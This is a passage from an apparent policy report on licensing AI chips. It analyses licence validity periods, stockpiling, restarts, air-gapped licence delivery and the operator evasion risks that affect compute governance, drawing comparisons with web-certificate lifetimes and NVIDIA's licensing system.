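Nonces avoid this limit, because the chip doesn't need a permanent record of old licences. Petrie's 2024 paper proposes them as a fallback for chips without suitable memory, and the 2025 paper makes them the main method. With nonces, however, the operator can't load spare licences in advance. If the chip restarts while a licence is on its way, it will generate a new nonce and reject the licence when it arrives. The licence request also has to leave the building, which is a problem for closed sites.

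Nonces work only if the random numbers are unpredictable, which is hard to verify. Petrie therefore proposes that some of the security blocks in the 2025 design combine a fixed block ID with a count of licences used, stored in antifuses, another kind of memory that can be written only once. Writing to antifuses takes a high voltage from outside the memory, and Petrie notes that an attacker might disable that supply. The chip should therefore check that the new count has been stored before granting any use.

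Another variant uses no cryptography. Each block shares 10,000 secret bits with the issuer, and each licence reveals 50 of them, chosen by the nonce. After 100 licences, an eavesdropper would know about half the bits and would need around 2<sup>25</sup> guesses to forge the next licence. With a forced delay of one second per guess, those guesses would take about a year. Monthly renewal uses 60 licences in five years, which leaves about 40 for restarts before the chip exceeds the 100 in Petrie's estimate.

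### Why a restart means a renewal

Petrie's 2025 design, like the 2024 one, discards any unused allowance at a restart, so every security block then needs a new licence before it can do anything. This is a nuisance, but it means the block can keep its allowance in ordinary temporary memory, and an operator can never gain by cutting the power.

NVIDIA's commercial software takes the opposite approach. A virtual machine without a licence starts at full capability, according to NVIDIA. Its performance drops after 20 minutes, and after 24 hours it can no longer run CUDA, the software layer that most AI programs on NVIDIA chips use. The timer starts when the machine boots, so a customer can presumably get another 20 minutes with each reboot, which a software seller can tolerate but a regulator probably couldn't.

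A chip that starts from zero after a restart needs a new licence each time, which is a burden for a large operator. If 100,000 chips each restart once a month, the issuer must process more than 3,300 unscheduled renewals a day. Restarts also use up fuses in designs that record licence IDs. If the chip with 64 fuses and four-week licences restarts at random about once every four weeks, it will lose more than a third of each licence on average, and its fuses will last a little over three years instead of five.

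The alternative is to save the meter reading. O'Gara and colleagues consider flash memory inside the protected part of the chip, but writing to flash is slow and wears it out. Saving once a second would take about 158 million writes in five years, compared with about 44,000 for saving once an hour. But with hourly saving, an operator could cut the power just before each save, and the use since the last save would not be counted. O'Gara and colleagues suggest adding a capacitor, which would store enough electricity to save the final reading after the power is cut. Alternatively, the chip could add a fixed amount to its recorded use every time it starts. If that amount is at least an hour's worth, the operator gains nothing by cutting the power.

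### Stopping, slowing down or losing one function

Slowing a chip when its licence expires is less severe than stopping it, but how much less depends on the remaining speed. At 1% of full speed, the level in the RAND scheme, a smuggler's 2,400 expired chips would be equivalent to 24 chips at full speed. At 20%, they would be equivalent to 480, which is still a useful computer.

*Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* tests more selective methods on a simulated A100. An AI model first reads the prompt, then produces the answer piece by piece. Reducing the chip's shared cache, a fast memory close to the processors, to an eighth of its size slows the core calculations of the first stage by 80% and those of the second by only 3%. Making the cache respond eight times more slowly has almost the opposite effect. All the tested limits take full effect within about 80,000 cycles.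 The paper gives this as 50 milliseconds, apparently by mistake, since an A100 runs 80,000 cycles in under 60 microseconds.

These tests cover running models but not training them. Training also involves large matrix multiplications, so it would probably respond more like the first stage, but that would need testing. A selective limit also gives the operator a reason to rearrange the work to depend less on the restricted part.

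Disabling a single function can restrict a user almost as much as shutting the chip down. When NVIDIA's software turns off CUDA on an unlicensed virtual machine, the machine can still draw graphics at three frames a second, but that is little use to an AI developer. NVIDIA's *About GRID Licensing Reference* says the restrictions end when the machine gets a licence, and restrictions on an unlicensed chip should end the same way.

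To force an update, the penalty for an expired licence has to be worse for the operator than updating. Almost any commercial operator would update if the chip slowed to 1% of its normal speed, but at 20% some might keep the old firmware, especially if the new version blocks their most valuable work.

### When a licence expires during a training run

A 90-day training run on 100,000 chips would need 14 of Petrie's example licences per chip, or 1.4 million in total. If the operator has loaded them in advance, each chip halts briefly every 6.8 days and then continues. Because the chips constantly exchange results, a pause in one can hold up many others, so it would be best for them all to renew together. The 2025 design could avoid the pause, because a block can add a new licence to its allowance before the allowance runs out.

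If the next licence doesn't arrive, the training run stops. Developers regularly save copies of a model during training, so an operator who saves every hour loses at most an hour of work, plus the time the chips stand idle. Petrie doesn't specify whether the operator could still copy data out of a halted chip. If the chips instead slowed to 1% speed, the operator might be able to save the model, but a week of remaining training would take almost two years.

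Expiry could be messier in the 2025 design because each block counts the operations it controls, so the busiest blocks would probably use up their allowance first. A block with no allowance stops doing its part of the calculation, and the chip may produce wrong results before anyone notices. The operator would need to see the lowest allowance on each chip and pause the run before it reached zero.

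Expiry also leaves the saved model intact, so the operator can move it to other chips with valid licences and continue the run. If the next licence requires firmware with a lower limit on training, the run may be unable to resume on the original chips. An operator who expects this has a strong reason to secure enough allowance for the whole run before starting.

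## Short or long validity: the trade-off

An operator who dislikes a firmware update can ignore it until the current licence expires, which could be up to three months if licences last that long. Petrie and Aarne therefore see a case for shorter licences. But each renewal takes the operator some work, and if a renewal goes wrong, chips stop working even though their owner has broken no rule.

Suppose one renewal in a hundred fails, perhaps because a script breaks or a courier is late. A site that renews every 90 days, or about four times a year, has a 4% chance of at least one stoppage in a year. With weekly renewals the chance is 41%, and with daily renewals it is 97%. To keep it at 4% with daily renewals, the site could let only about one renewal in 9,000 fail. Good automation might be that reliable, but a person delivering each licence on a memory stick probably wouldn't be.

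### The periods proposed so far

How much use each licence should allow is still an open question. O'Gara and colleagues list it as a topic for research, and the validity periods in the design papers are mostly examples.

The usual example of a validity period is three months. Petrie and Aarne use it for the chip licence. In *Part III* of the same report, Aarne and Petrie (2025) also use it for the lifetime of a firmware version, but suggest about one month for the earliest versions, which are the most likely to need fixes.

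For the 2025 design with thousands of security blocks, Petrie suggests that licences stay valid for days. If the connection between the chips and the issuer breaks, the operator then has time to find another route, such as a satellite link or a person carrying a storage device. This need sets a minimum validity, while the worry about ignored updates sets a maximum.

Other parts of the same paper assume different periods. One type of block gets a licence every day, and the type without cryptography gets one a month. The estimate of how many licences the issuer would ever sign is based on two per block per day. For a million chips with a thousand blocks each, that is two billion licences a day, or about 23,000 a second. At that rate computers would have to do all the signing, though people could still decide which operators to approve.

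The proposals range from half a day to three months, partly because they have different purposes. Petrie's off-switch is mainly for stolen and diverted chips, and a thief can use a stolen chip until its licence expires. The flexHEG report focuses more on rules that states negotiate. If states have spent a year agreeing on a rule, another month before it reaches every chip may not matter much.

### The longest possible delay

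Let *r* be the time left on a chip's current licence when the issuer raises the minimum firmware version, and let *v*<sub>1</sub>, *v*<sub>2</sub>, … *v*<sub>k</sub> be the validity of each unused licence the operator holds for that chip. The operator can use them one after another, so:

longest delay = *r* + *v*<sub>1</sub> + *v*<sub>2</sub> + … + *v*<sub>k</sub>

If every licence lasts for a period *L*, and the chip has just started one and has *k* more loaded, the operator can keep the old firmware for (*k* + 1) × *L*. An operator who loads 14 of Petrie's 6.8-day licences before a long training run can therefore keep it for up to 95 days. That is slightly longer than a single 90-day licence would allow, even though each licence is much shorter. The issuer should first decide how much unused licence time an operator may hold in total, and then how to divide it into licences.

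Validity periods add up if each licence starts when the chip loads it. If licences have calendar expiry dates instead, the longest delay is the time until the latest expiry date on any licence the operator holds, which the issuer can look up in its own records.

If licences count clock cycles, the formula gives running time, so an operator can make a licence last longer in calendar time by leaving chips idle.

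### Stockpiling

Spare licences are the simplest way for operators to protect against a late delivery. A spare weekly licence gives an operator one more week to fix a failed renewal, but it also lets a dishonest operator stay on the old firmware for another week.

One remedy is to cap the number of unused licences per chip. With weekly licences and a cap of one spare, the longest delay is 14 days. The cap is hard to enforce because the issuer knows how many licences it has signed but not how many the chip has used. If the issuer signs one a week regardless of use, a chip that stands idle for ten weeks will have ten unused licences.

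Petrie's suggested attestation of used licences would reveal such a reserve, but not how much of the latest licence is left. In the 2024 design, a chip records a licence as used when the licence is loaded, so an operator could load one, send the attestation and receive another while the meter was still full. The longest delay would then be 2*L*. If the attestation also included the meter reading, the issuer could wait until the meter was nearly empty before sending the next licence.

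Petrie rates this kind of attestation as medium importance, below firmware verification and secure memory. That is reasonable if the aim is to disable smuggled chips, since the issuer can stop signing licences for a missing chip. The rating is harder to accept for forcing updates, because without some check on stockpiled licences, the length of a licence doesn't limit how long an update can be delayed.

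If an issuer can't get reports from a site but the chips have reliable clocks, it can instead set a deadline for activating each licence. Suppose each licence lasts a week once loaded and must be loaded within 14 days of signing. A chip on the old firmware will then run out of valid licences no later than 21 days after the issuer signs the last one for that firmware, however many the operator has saved.

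Nonces stop operators from stockpiling licence files, but an operator might still build up a reserve inside the chip. Petrie's security blocks add each new licence to the remaining allowance, and Petrie's rules for that allowance include no upper limit. An operator who requested a week's allowance every day could soon accumulate months' worth. A cap built into the block's circuits would prevent this, as would an issuer that counted requests. Restarting the chip would also erase the reserve.

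### How much computing fits into the delay

A delay of 90 days means more at a large site than at a small one. Suppose 10,000 chips each perform 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> operations a second, a plausible sustained speed for an H100. In 90 days they perform:

10,000 × (4 × 10<sup>14</sup>) × 90 × 86,400 ≈ 3.1 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations

| Time on old firmware | 10,000 chips | 100,000 chips |
|---|---|---|
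| 90 days | 3.1 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 3.1 × 10<sup>26</sup> |
| 30 days | 1.0 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 1.0 × 10<sup>26</sup> |
| 7 days | 2.4 × 10<sup>24</sup> | 2.4 × 10<sup>25</sup> |
| 1 day | 3.5 × 10<sup>23</sup> | 3.5 × 10<sup>24</sup> |

The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations, as Ansari notes. With a 90-day licence, an operator of 10,000 chips could train three models of that size after the issuer had decided to forbid it. With a weekly licence, the operator could train only a quarter of one. But a leading developer with 100,000 chips could train two in a week, and only the daily licence in the table would keep that developer below the EU threshold.

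An issuer could therefore give larger sites shorter licences. To limit each site to 10<sup>25</sup> operations on old firmware, it would give the site with 10,000 chips 29 days and the site with 100,000 chips just under three days. This wouldn't be possible if the firmware had one expiry date for everybody. Operators would have a reason to split large clusters between several companies on paper, so the issuer would need to know who really controls the chips.

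A licence of fixed length also permits more computation as clusters grow. Ansari reports that the computing used to train the most advanced models has doubled about every six months. If a developer's cluster grew that fast, after a year its licences would have to last about 22 days instead of 90 to permit the same number of operations.

### A simple cost model

The following illustrative model shows the trade-off between the costs of renewal and the costs of delay. All the dollar figures are invented.

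Let *L* be the validity period in years, *c* the cost of one renewal, λ the number of compulsory updates a year, and *h* the harm from delaying one update by a year. The operator renews 1/*L* times a year, at a cost of *c*/*L*. If updates arrive at random times and the operator always waits for the licence to run out, the average delay is *L*/2, so the harm each year is λ*hL*/2. The total is:

*C* = *c*/*L* + λ*hL*/2

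A longer period makes renewal cheaper but increases the harm. The total is lowest where its derivative, −*c*/*L*<sup>2</sup> + λ*h*/2, equals zero, which gives:

*L* = √(2*c* / λ*h*)

For example, a site with 10,000 chips might spend $5,200 of staff time on each renewal. One renewal in a hundred fails and leaves the whole site idle for a day, which at $2 per chip per hour costs $480,000, or $4,800 averaged over all renewals. The average cost per renewal, *c*, is therefore $10,000. If there are four compulsory updates a year, and delaying any of them by a year would do $2 million of harm, the best licence period is √(20,000 / 8,000,000) = 0.05 years, or about 18 days.

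| Validity period | Renewal cost per year | Harm from delay per year | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | $3,650,000 | $11,000 | $3,661,000 |
| 7 days | $521,000 | $77,000 | $598,000 |
| 18 days | $200,000 | $200,000 | $400,000 |
| 30 days | $122,000 | $329,000 | $451,000 |
| 90 days | $41,000 | $986,000 | $1,027,000 |

The total changes slowly near the best period, so an issuer that chose 30 days instead of 18 would raise the total by only about 13%. The square root also reduces the effect of errors in the inputs, which matters because nobody knows *h* to within a factor of 100. If the harm were 100 times greater, the best period would be ten times shorter, or just under two days.

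The average delay of *L*/2 assumes that operators don't time their renewals around the issuer's changes. An operator who sees a new version and expects the issuer to require it soon can renew just before the change and keep the old firmware for nearly the full period. The harm each year becomes λ*hL*, and the best period is √(*c* / λ*h*), or about 13 days in this example. If the operator also holds three spare licences, the delay is 4*L* and each licence should last only six and a half days.

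The issuer could make such timing harder by raising the minimum on the day the manufacturer releases the new firmware. Operators could still test the firmware until their licences expired, but an operator whose licence ended the next day would have almost no time to do so.

The model works best for harm that grows steadily with delay, such as the risk from an unpatched security hole, and works badly for a rule against one very large training run. If the run takes 60 days, a 50-day delay may cause little harm, but a 70-day delay may cause nearly all of the harm. For such a rule, the table of operations is a better guide than the formula, and the issuer should choose a licence period comfortably shorter than the run.

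### What happened to web certificates

There has been a similar argument over web certificates, which are signed files that tie a site's public key to its address. Browsers warn visitors if a site's certificate has expired. The CA/Browser Forum, a voluntary body of certificate issuers and browser makers, sets the limits on how long certificates may last. In April 2025 its members voted to reduce the maximum from 398 days to 47 in stages. The Forum's *Ballot SC081v3* (2025) records votes in favour from 25 issuers and from Apple, Google, Microsoft and Mozilla. Five issuers abstained and none voted against.

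According to the security blogger Helme, the maximum certificate lifetime is 200 days from 15 March 2026, 100 days from 15 March 2027 and 47 days from 15 March 2029. The text of a later ballot confirms that the 200-day limit is now in force (CA/Browser Forum, 2026). According to Wilson (2024), in *Ballot SC-081 Input Requested*, the 47-day limit lets issuers offer 45-day certificates, which many sites will renew after 30 days, without coming too close to the limit.

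The change reached websites with a lag, as a new minimum firmware version reaches chips. Stanford University IT told its users that certificates issued before 15 March 2026 would keep their longer validity, so a 398-day certificate issued on 14 March remains valid until mid-April 2027.

Let's Encrypt, a non-profit, has issued free certificates with a 90-day validity period since 2015. Its *Certificate Lifetime Rationale and Plans* explains that 90 days was short enough to push people towards automatic renewal but long enough for them to renew by hand. As the software improved, shorter periods became practical. The default will fall to 64 days in February 2027 and 45 days in February 2028. Hoffman-Andrews (2026), in *Shorter Certificate Lifetimes and Rate Limits*, expects this to double daily renewals.

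Let's Encrypt also offers certificates that last 160 hours, just over six days. It made them generally available in January 2026, but they are optional. McPherrin (2026), in *6-day and IP Address Certificates are Generally Available*, says there is no plan to make them the default because not everyone has automated renewal. Let's Encrypt favours short periods and its customers mostly want to comply, yet it hasn't made six days compulsory. An issuer of chip licences that required weekly renewal from the start would be asking more of its operators than Let's Encrypt asks of its customers.

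Web certificates also suggest that it is better to let permission expire than to cancel it. An issuer that learns a certificate is unsafe can revoke it by publishing a notice that browsers should stop trusting it. The browser has to look up that notice, and the lookup slows down the page and sometimes fails. Issuers also don't always revoke certificates when they should, even when the rules set a deadline. An expiry date avoids these problems because it is in the certificate itself and the browser needs only a clock to check it. The CA/Browser Forum calls validity periods and their enforcement "incredibly reliable" by comparison.

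The case for expiry is stronger for chips than for the web. On the web, revocation fails mainly through neglect and poor connections, but a chip's operator could deliberately keep a revocation notice from reaching the chip. Petrie and colleagues therefore treat refusal to renew as the way to revoke a licence.

As with ordinary software updates, the comparison is weaker on enforcement, because people who use a browser want its check to work.

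Shorter periods can also lead users to abandon the system. TWCA, a Taiwanese certificate issuer that abstained in the 2025 vote, called the cut from 100 days to 47 "too drastic". AppViewX's *CA/Browser Forum and 47 Days* quotes TWCA's warning that sites unable to automate might give up encrypted connections. The equivalent for AI chips would be buyers switching to hardware with no licence check, if any were available.

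### Outages caused by expiry

The British mobile network O2 lost its 2G, 3G and 4G data services at 4:30 am on 6 December 2018, according to the telecoms regulator Ofcom. The supplier, Ericsson, said the main cause was an expired certificate in its software. Tech Monitor (2018) reported that the outage lasted close to 24 hours and also hit companies in an estimated 11 countries. Computer Weekly reported that the Japanese network SoftBank was also affected.

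*Expired certificates to blame in O2 outage* (Daffron and Quantrill, 2018) reports that the outage affected 25 million O2 customers. ITPro's *O2 outage* gives 32 million, which probably includes customers of other brands that use O2's network. O2 planned to ask Ericsson for tens of millions of pounds in compensation.

The repair was slow partly because engineers needed most of the day to find the cause. They also reported that the expired certificate blocked remote access, so somebody had to update each affected system in person, according to bit-tech's *Ericsson certificate expiry downs mobile data networks*. Chip licensing could fail in the same way if the connection that delivers new licences relies on a certificate. If that certificate expires unnoticed, the chips will stop a few days or weeks later, and the operator will have to find another way to deliver licences before the chips can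 restart.

O2 and SoftBank, neither of which was resisting an update, depended on an expiry date in another company's software, and that date arrived in every country at once. The same could happen to AI chips if an issuer signed a large batch of licences with one expiry date and then had trouble producing the next batch.

Smaller failures of this kind seem to be common. Encryption Consulting, a company that sells certificate services, cites a survey by the certificate issuer DigiCert in which 37.5% of organisations traced an outage to an expired certificate. Both companies profit from concern about the problem, so the figure may be too high.

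Issuers can fail too. Encryption Consulting also reports that Let's Encrypt stopped issuing certificates for about two and a half hours on 8 May 2026 because of an error in some of its own certificates. A pause that short is harmless for any site that renews its 90-day or even six-day certificates early, but if chips had depended on the issuer for licences lasting only a few hours, it could have stopped many of them.

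### Renewing early

Many websites renew a certificate when two-thirds of its life has passed, which Let's Encrypt's *Decreasing Certificate Lifetimes to 45 Days* describes as acceptable practice. This leaves the last third for fixing problems. The same rule would leave 30 days for a 90-day licence, 15 days for a 45-day licence, a little over two days for a 160-hour licence, and eight hours for a one-day licence.

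O2's outage lasted nearly 24 hours, even though a large company and its supplier were working urgently to fix it. If operators need at least that long to repair a failed renewal, and they renew after two-thirds of a licence's term, the licence should last at least three days so that one day is left for repairs. This fits Petrie's suggestion of "days". It is also a reason against the daily and twice-daily licences in Petrie's other estimates, unless operators may hold a spare licence.

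Renewing a licence two-thirds of the way through its term *L*, instead of at expiry, means 50% more renewals a year. It also raises the average time a reluctant operator can delay an update from *L*/2 to 2*L*/3, because the licence always has between *L*/3 and *L* left, instead of between zero and *L*. The longest delay stays at *L* if each new licence runs from the day the issuer signs it, but rises to 4*L*/3 if the issuer adds the new period to the end of the old one.

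Shortening certificates' validity can break systems that renew at a fixed interval. Software that renews every 60 days works with 90-day certificates, but with 45-day certificates it leaves a site without a valid one for 15 days. According to *Why the intermediate jump to 64 day certs*, a discussion on Let's Encrypt's user forum, this is why Let's Encrypt will use an intermediate default of 64 days for a year, which is just long enough for such software. An issuer shortening chip licences should likewise announce each step well in advance.

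Let's Encrypt has a better solution, ACME Renewal Information, which lets the issuer tell a site's software when to renew. A licence issuer could do something similar after an urgent security fix by asking all connected operators to update and fetch new licences that day. Willing operators would do so however long their old licences had left. The validity period would then matter mainly for operators who ignored the request or never received it, so the issuer could make it somewhat longer.

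### Grace periods and staggered expiry

A grace period helps only if the chip runs more slowly during it. Otherwise, an operator who wants to delay will treat a 90-day licence with seven days' grace as a 97-day licence. At 10% of normal speed, a week's grace gives the operator less than a day's worth of normal computing, but that may be enough to save a model or keep an important service running. An honest operator can also notice the slowdown and learn that something is wrong before the chips stop completely.

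Staggered expiry works better against accidents. A site with 10,000 chips on 90-day licences could divide them into ten groups and renew one group every nine days. A failed renewal would then stop 1,000 chips instead of 10,000. The site would have ten times as many renewals, so its average loss would be about the same if each failure were independent. But if one group stops because of a fault that affects them all, the operator has nine days to fix it before the next group is due, a warning that O2 did not have.

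The chips in one training run should still renew together, so staggering renewals suits separate jobs, separate sites, and services that can lose some chips without failing. Staggering doesn't change the longest delay for any one chip, but an operator could move forbidden work to whichever group had the most time left.

### Should licences get longer or shorter over time?

Aarne and Petrie expect firmware lifetimes to grow as bugs become rarer. The cost model supports this, since the best validity period doubles if the number of compulsory updates falls from 12 a year to three.

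Web certificates have instead become shorter-lived. The first version of the industry's rules allowed them to last 60 months, with a planned cut to 39, and the limit will be 47 days by 2029. Browser makers had long wanted shorter periods for security reasons, and automatic renewal made them practical. In the model, if automation cuts the cost of a renewal to a hundredth, the best validity period falls to a tenth. That would outweigh the effect of more mature firmware several times over.

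A sensible schedule might therefore start with licences that last about a month, while the firmware is new and operators are still learning to renew. After that, the length could depend on how much work renewal takes at each kind of site. A connected data centre that renews automatically could move to a week or less. An air-gapped site where somebody carries in every licence by hand would need to stay at a month or more, unless it installed a data diode to receive them automatically.

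## Delivering licences without an internet connection

An air-gapped site can get its licences by any route that brings a small file into the building, because the chip checks the issuer's signature on each one. Every chip will reject a file if a courier changes a single digit, and a copied licence is useless because each licence works only once, on one chip. The issuer could even post all its licences on a public website or broadcast them by satellite, as long as it stopped signing licences for stolen chips.

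For the same reason, Petrie suggests in the 2024 paper that manufacturers could distribute licences from the servers they already run. The regulator would still sign them, so a manufacturer couldn't approve one by accident.

People along the route can still lose a licence or hold it back until the chips stop. They can also learn how many chips a site has by counting the device IDs. The 2025 design includes a block type without cryptography, which needs a private channel because each licence for it reveals some of the block's secret bits.

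### One-way and two-way delivery

If the issuer signs licences in advance for known device IDs, the operator sends out a list of IDs once, perhaps before the chips are installed. After that, data only has to travel into the site.

If each licence has to match a fresh nonce from the site, data also has to leave the site before every renewal. An inward data diode therefore can't be the only link. A typical diode is an optical fibre with a transmitter at the outside end and only a receiver at the inside end, so no signal can return. It can deliver a licence but can't send the issuer the nonce needed to make it. A second diode pointing outward would solve this, but it would also let data leave the site, which the operator wanted to prevent.

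Restarts make the difference larger, because a restarted chip needs a new licence. A chip can load a spare at once if the issuer signs licences in advance, but a chip that uses nonces stays idle until someone has carried a new nonce out and brought a licence back. Suppose each of these chips restarts after an average of 30 days of running, and a staff member carries a drive to a connected computer and back within an hour. At any time, a little under 2% of the chips would be waiting for a licence with one trip a day, and about 10% with one trip a week.

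Petrie's block type with a counter could avoid the outward trip. An issuer that knows the block's ID and how many licences the block has used can work out the next nonce and sign a licence for it in advance. That would bring back one-way delivery, but also the possibility of stockpiling, and it would work only if every block on the chip were of this type.

Even when a chip can renew its licence without sending data out, the issuer may want it to send some. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests making renewal depend on chips reporting their activity, their location or their compliance with limits. Petrie and Aarne suggest giving a chip its next licence only after auditors have received evidence that its earlier use followed the rules. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes chips that periodically send out certificates and lose some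 of their functions if no confirmation of receipt comes back in time. Memory sticks could carry the data for all these schemes, but an operator who allows no data out can't take part.

### How much data has to leave

Petrie estimates that sending out nonces takes about 10 kB of data and notes that this may worry the owners of air-gapped data centres. The paper doesn't say whether the figure is for a chip or a whole site, but the design implies that it is for one chip at one renewal. A 128-bit nonce is 16 bytes, and Petrie's estimate of the number of licences assumes 1,000 blocks per chip:

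1,000 × 16 bytes = 16 kB

A site with 10,000 such chips would therefore send out about 160 MB at each renewal, or 1.6 GB if each chip had 10,000 blocks.

Someone could hide stolen data among the nonces. Nonces are random numbers, and well-encrypted data looks random too, so an inspector can't tell the two apart by reading them. At 160 MB per renewal, smuggling out a model with a trillion parameters stored at one byte each would take 6,250 renewals, or 120 years if renewals are weekly. But 160 MB is enough for millions of lines of source code, and the password to a server would fit in a single nonce.

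Malware on the computer that collects the nonces would have trouble leaking data unnoticed. If it replaced real nonces with stolen data, the issuer would sign licences for the wrong numbers, and the blocks whose nonces were missing would stop working. If it added extra numbers, the file would be too long. A chip with a hidden flaw in its random number generator is more dangerous, because it could generate nonces that contain a message and still accept the licences for them as usual. Petrie lists preventing such leaks among the design's security goals, and suggests auditing the finished design and taking apart a sample of chips to look for unauthorised changes.

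Software at the site could also shrink the file by combining all the nonces into one 32-byte fingerprint for the issuer to sign. Each block would then need a short proof that its nonce was part of the fingerprint, and extra circuits to check the proof. A person could read the 32 bytes off a screen and type them into a computer outside, so no drive would have to leave the building. Someone could still smuggle out a stolen encryption key in those 32 bytes, but not source code. The issuer couldn't tell from the fingerprint how many chips it was licensing, because a fingerprint of 10,000 chips' nonces looks the same as one of 12,000 chips' nonces.

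An operator could also replace the nonces from idle chips on the full list with nonces from smuggled chips, because in the main version of the 2025 design a nonce doesn't identify the chip that made it. The issuer could prevent this by requiring each chip to sign its nonces with its own private key.

### A site with 10,000 chips

Consider an air-gapped site with 10,000 chips on licences that each allow 30 days of use. The chips follow Petrie's 2024 design, with a minimum firmware version added. They run firmware version 7, and the issuer has just decided to require version 8.

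1. **Collecting device IDs.** The site's management software reads the ID of every chip and writes a list. At 16 bytes each, the list takes up 160 kB. The operator compares it with delivery records to find any chips that are missing.
2. **Requesting.** A staff member takes the list to a connected computer outside the secure area and sends it to the issuer. Petrie suggests email or a web portal, and says the application could also ask for the owner, the location and the purpose. The operator has to repeat this step only when chips are added or replaced.
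3. **Signing.** The issuer checks the list against its own records and signs 10,000 licences, each with minimum version 8.
4. **Carrying in.** On day 20, a staff member downloads the licences and the new firmware. A checking computer outside the secure area tests every signature, throws away anything that isn't a licence or signed firmware, and copies the rest to a new disc.
5. **Distributing.** A server inside the site sorts the licences by device ID and sends each to the right machine. At a minute per chip, a person doing this by hand would need 167 hours. A script that took ten seconds per chip and handled 100 chips at once would finish in 17 minutes. Server makers already have the necessary tools. Lenovo, for example, lets customers install licences for Intel processors through a web interface that scripts can use.
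6. **Installing the firmware.** The licences go in first, because a chip keeps a licence that needs newer firmware until it has that firmware. The operator then updates 100 chips, runs them for a day or two, and updates the rest in groups. A chip that restarts on day 22 loses its last eight days of allowance and starts the new licence at once, so it will need another by day 52 instead of day 60.
7. **Confirming.** The server lists the chips that have accepted both files. A few will probably fail, for instance because a technician replaced a faulty chip after step 1 and the new one has a different ID. The operator has about a week to get licences for those.

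After the first month, each renewal takes one trip and perhaps a day of staff time. The issuer doesn't need confirmation that the update worked, because any chip still on version 7 stops once its old licence and any spare licences that accept version 7 expire. If the issuer wants to know which chips have updated, step 7 must also produce an attestation that somebody carries off the site.

The files are small enough for any of these steps. A licence consists of about 36 bytes of contents (16 for the device ID, 8 each for the licence ID and the allowance, and 4 for the minimum version) plus a signature. For the 2025 design, Petrie chose ECDSA, an ordinary method that produces 64-byte signatures. A large quantum computer could forge these, so Petrie wants some blocks to use post-quantum methods, which are designed to resist such a computer but produce much longer signatures. The table includes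 two post-quantum methods that the US government has standardised, ML-DSA and SLH-DSA.

| Signature method | One signature | 10,000 chips with one licence each | 10,000 chips with 1,000 blocks each |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECDSA | 64 bytes | 1 MB | 640 MB |
| ML-DSA-65 | 3,309 bytes | 33 MB | 33 GB |
| SLH-DSA (shortest) | 7,856 bytes | 79 MB | 79 GB |

The last column counts only the signatures. Even 79 GB fits on a memory stick, so the extra data would hardly matter to somebody carrying licences by hand, but it would noticeably lengthen delivery over a slow radio link. A longer licence may also not fit in the chip's input buffer. Intel's server processors receive licences through a 1,024-byte buffer, less than a third the size of one ML-DSA-65 signature, so a chip with a similar buffer would have to accept the licence in pieces.

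### Comparing the channels

The delays in this table are rough estimates for a site with 10,000 chips.

| Channel | Direction | Delay | Labour | Risk of bringing in malicious files |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email or web portal | Both | Minutes | Very little | None until someone carries the file across the air gap |
| Reusable memory stick | Both | About an hour from a nearby connected computer | One trip per delivery | High |
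| Write-once disc that stays inside | Inward | About an hour | One trip per delivery, plus disposal | Medium |
| Courier from the issuer | Both | A day or more | High | High, since more people handle the drive |
| Satellite broadcast | Inward | Minutes | Little once the receiver works | Medium |
| Inward data diode | Inward | Seconds or minutes | Little once installed | Medium |
| Typing by hand | Both | Minutes | Too much for 10,000 licences | Very low |

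The signature protects the chip from a forged licence, but malware on the drive can still attack the computer that reads it, before the licence reaches any chip. The Stuxnet worm, which damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges and was discovered in 2010, is widely believed to have entered an air-gapped plant on a memory stick. A data diode stops malware from sending anything back, but it doesn't keep malware out.

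Licences are easier to screen than most files, because each has the same length and a signature that any computer can check. Firmware is larger and more complicated, but it carries the manufacturer's signature and arrives less often. An operator could therefore send only licences through the diode and bring in firmware on disc after closer inspection.

For a site that uses licences signed in advance, an inward diode is probably the best regular channel. For a site that uses nonces, a person carrying a drive may be better than a permanent outward link, since somebody can check how large each file is and how often files leave. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* allows for this, since its chips can request renewal either digitally or through people.

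### NVIDIA's licences for closed networks

NVIDIA already runs a commercial licence system that works at offline sites, though it licenses virtual-machine software rather than use of the chip. The customer installs a licence server, the Delegated License Service, inside its own network. The server has no connection to NVIDIA, so staff download licences from NVIDIA's website and upload them to the server by hand, according to NVIDIA's *License System User Guide*.

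NVIDIA's *License System Quick Start Guide*, which covers version 4.0.0 of the system, describes how to license an air-gapped site. Staff copy the ID, name and description of the site's licence server, enter them on NVIDIA's website from a connected computer, and download a file of at most 20 MB. They then install the file on the server, and virtual machines borrow licences from it over the local network. A machine with no network connection can use a licence file stored on its own disk. NVIDIA still offers both methods.

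Businesses evidently accept licences that staff carry in by hand, and one small file can serve a whole site. But each file lasts up to three years, so staff rarely have to bring in a new one. NVIDIA's *Delegated License Service Release Notes*, last updated in April 2026, describe warnings that start 90 days before the file expires. A monthly chip licence would last only a third as long as that warning period.

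Enforcement is also much weaker than a regulator would need. The customer owns the server that hands out the licences. A virtual machine that loses contact with the server keeps working at full capability for seven days by default, and NVIDIA's *Licensing* says that customers with their own server can change this period. For some uses, NVIDIA relies on the contract alone. NVIDIA's *Virtual GPU Client Licensing User Guide* says that in those cases the status command reports a product as licensed even when no licence has been checked out. A governance scheme could distribute licences through a similar local server, but each chip would still have to check the issuer's signature itself.

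NVIDIA's system links licences to software versions. Drivers from version 18 onward can't get a licence from a server running version 3.3 or earlier of the licence system, so a customer who wants a new driver must update the server first. Unlike a minimum firmware version, though, this rule lets customers keep an old driver and an old server.

The documentation also records faults that designers of chip licences should expect. On some air-gapped Windows machines, NVIDIA's software can't get a licence because it needs root certificates, the files a computer uses to decide whose signatures to trust, and Windows normally gets these through online updates. A chip with the issuer's key built in wouldn't have this problem, but the computers that deliver its licences might. NVIDIA also listed an unresolved fault in version 3.5.0 where some of the tokens that connect machines to the server don't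 strictly expire after one year, and restarting certain services resets their start and end times.

NVIDIA also warns air-gapped customers to keep the first licence file until they have installed it, because they can't download it again. An issuer of chip licences signed in advance could safely resend a lost file, because each licence works only once and on one chip.

### Intel On Demand

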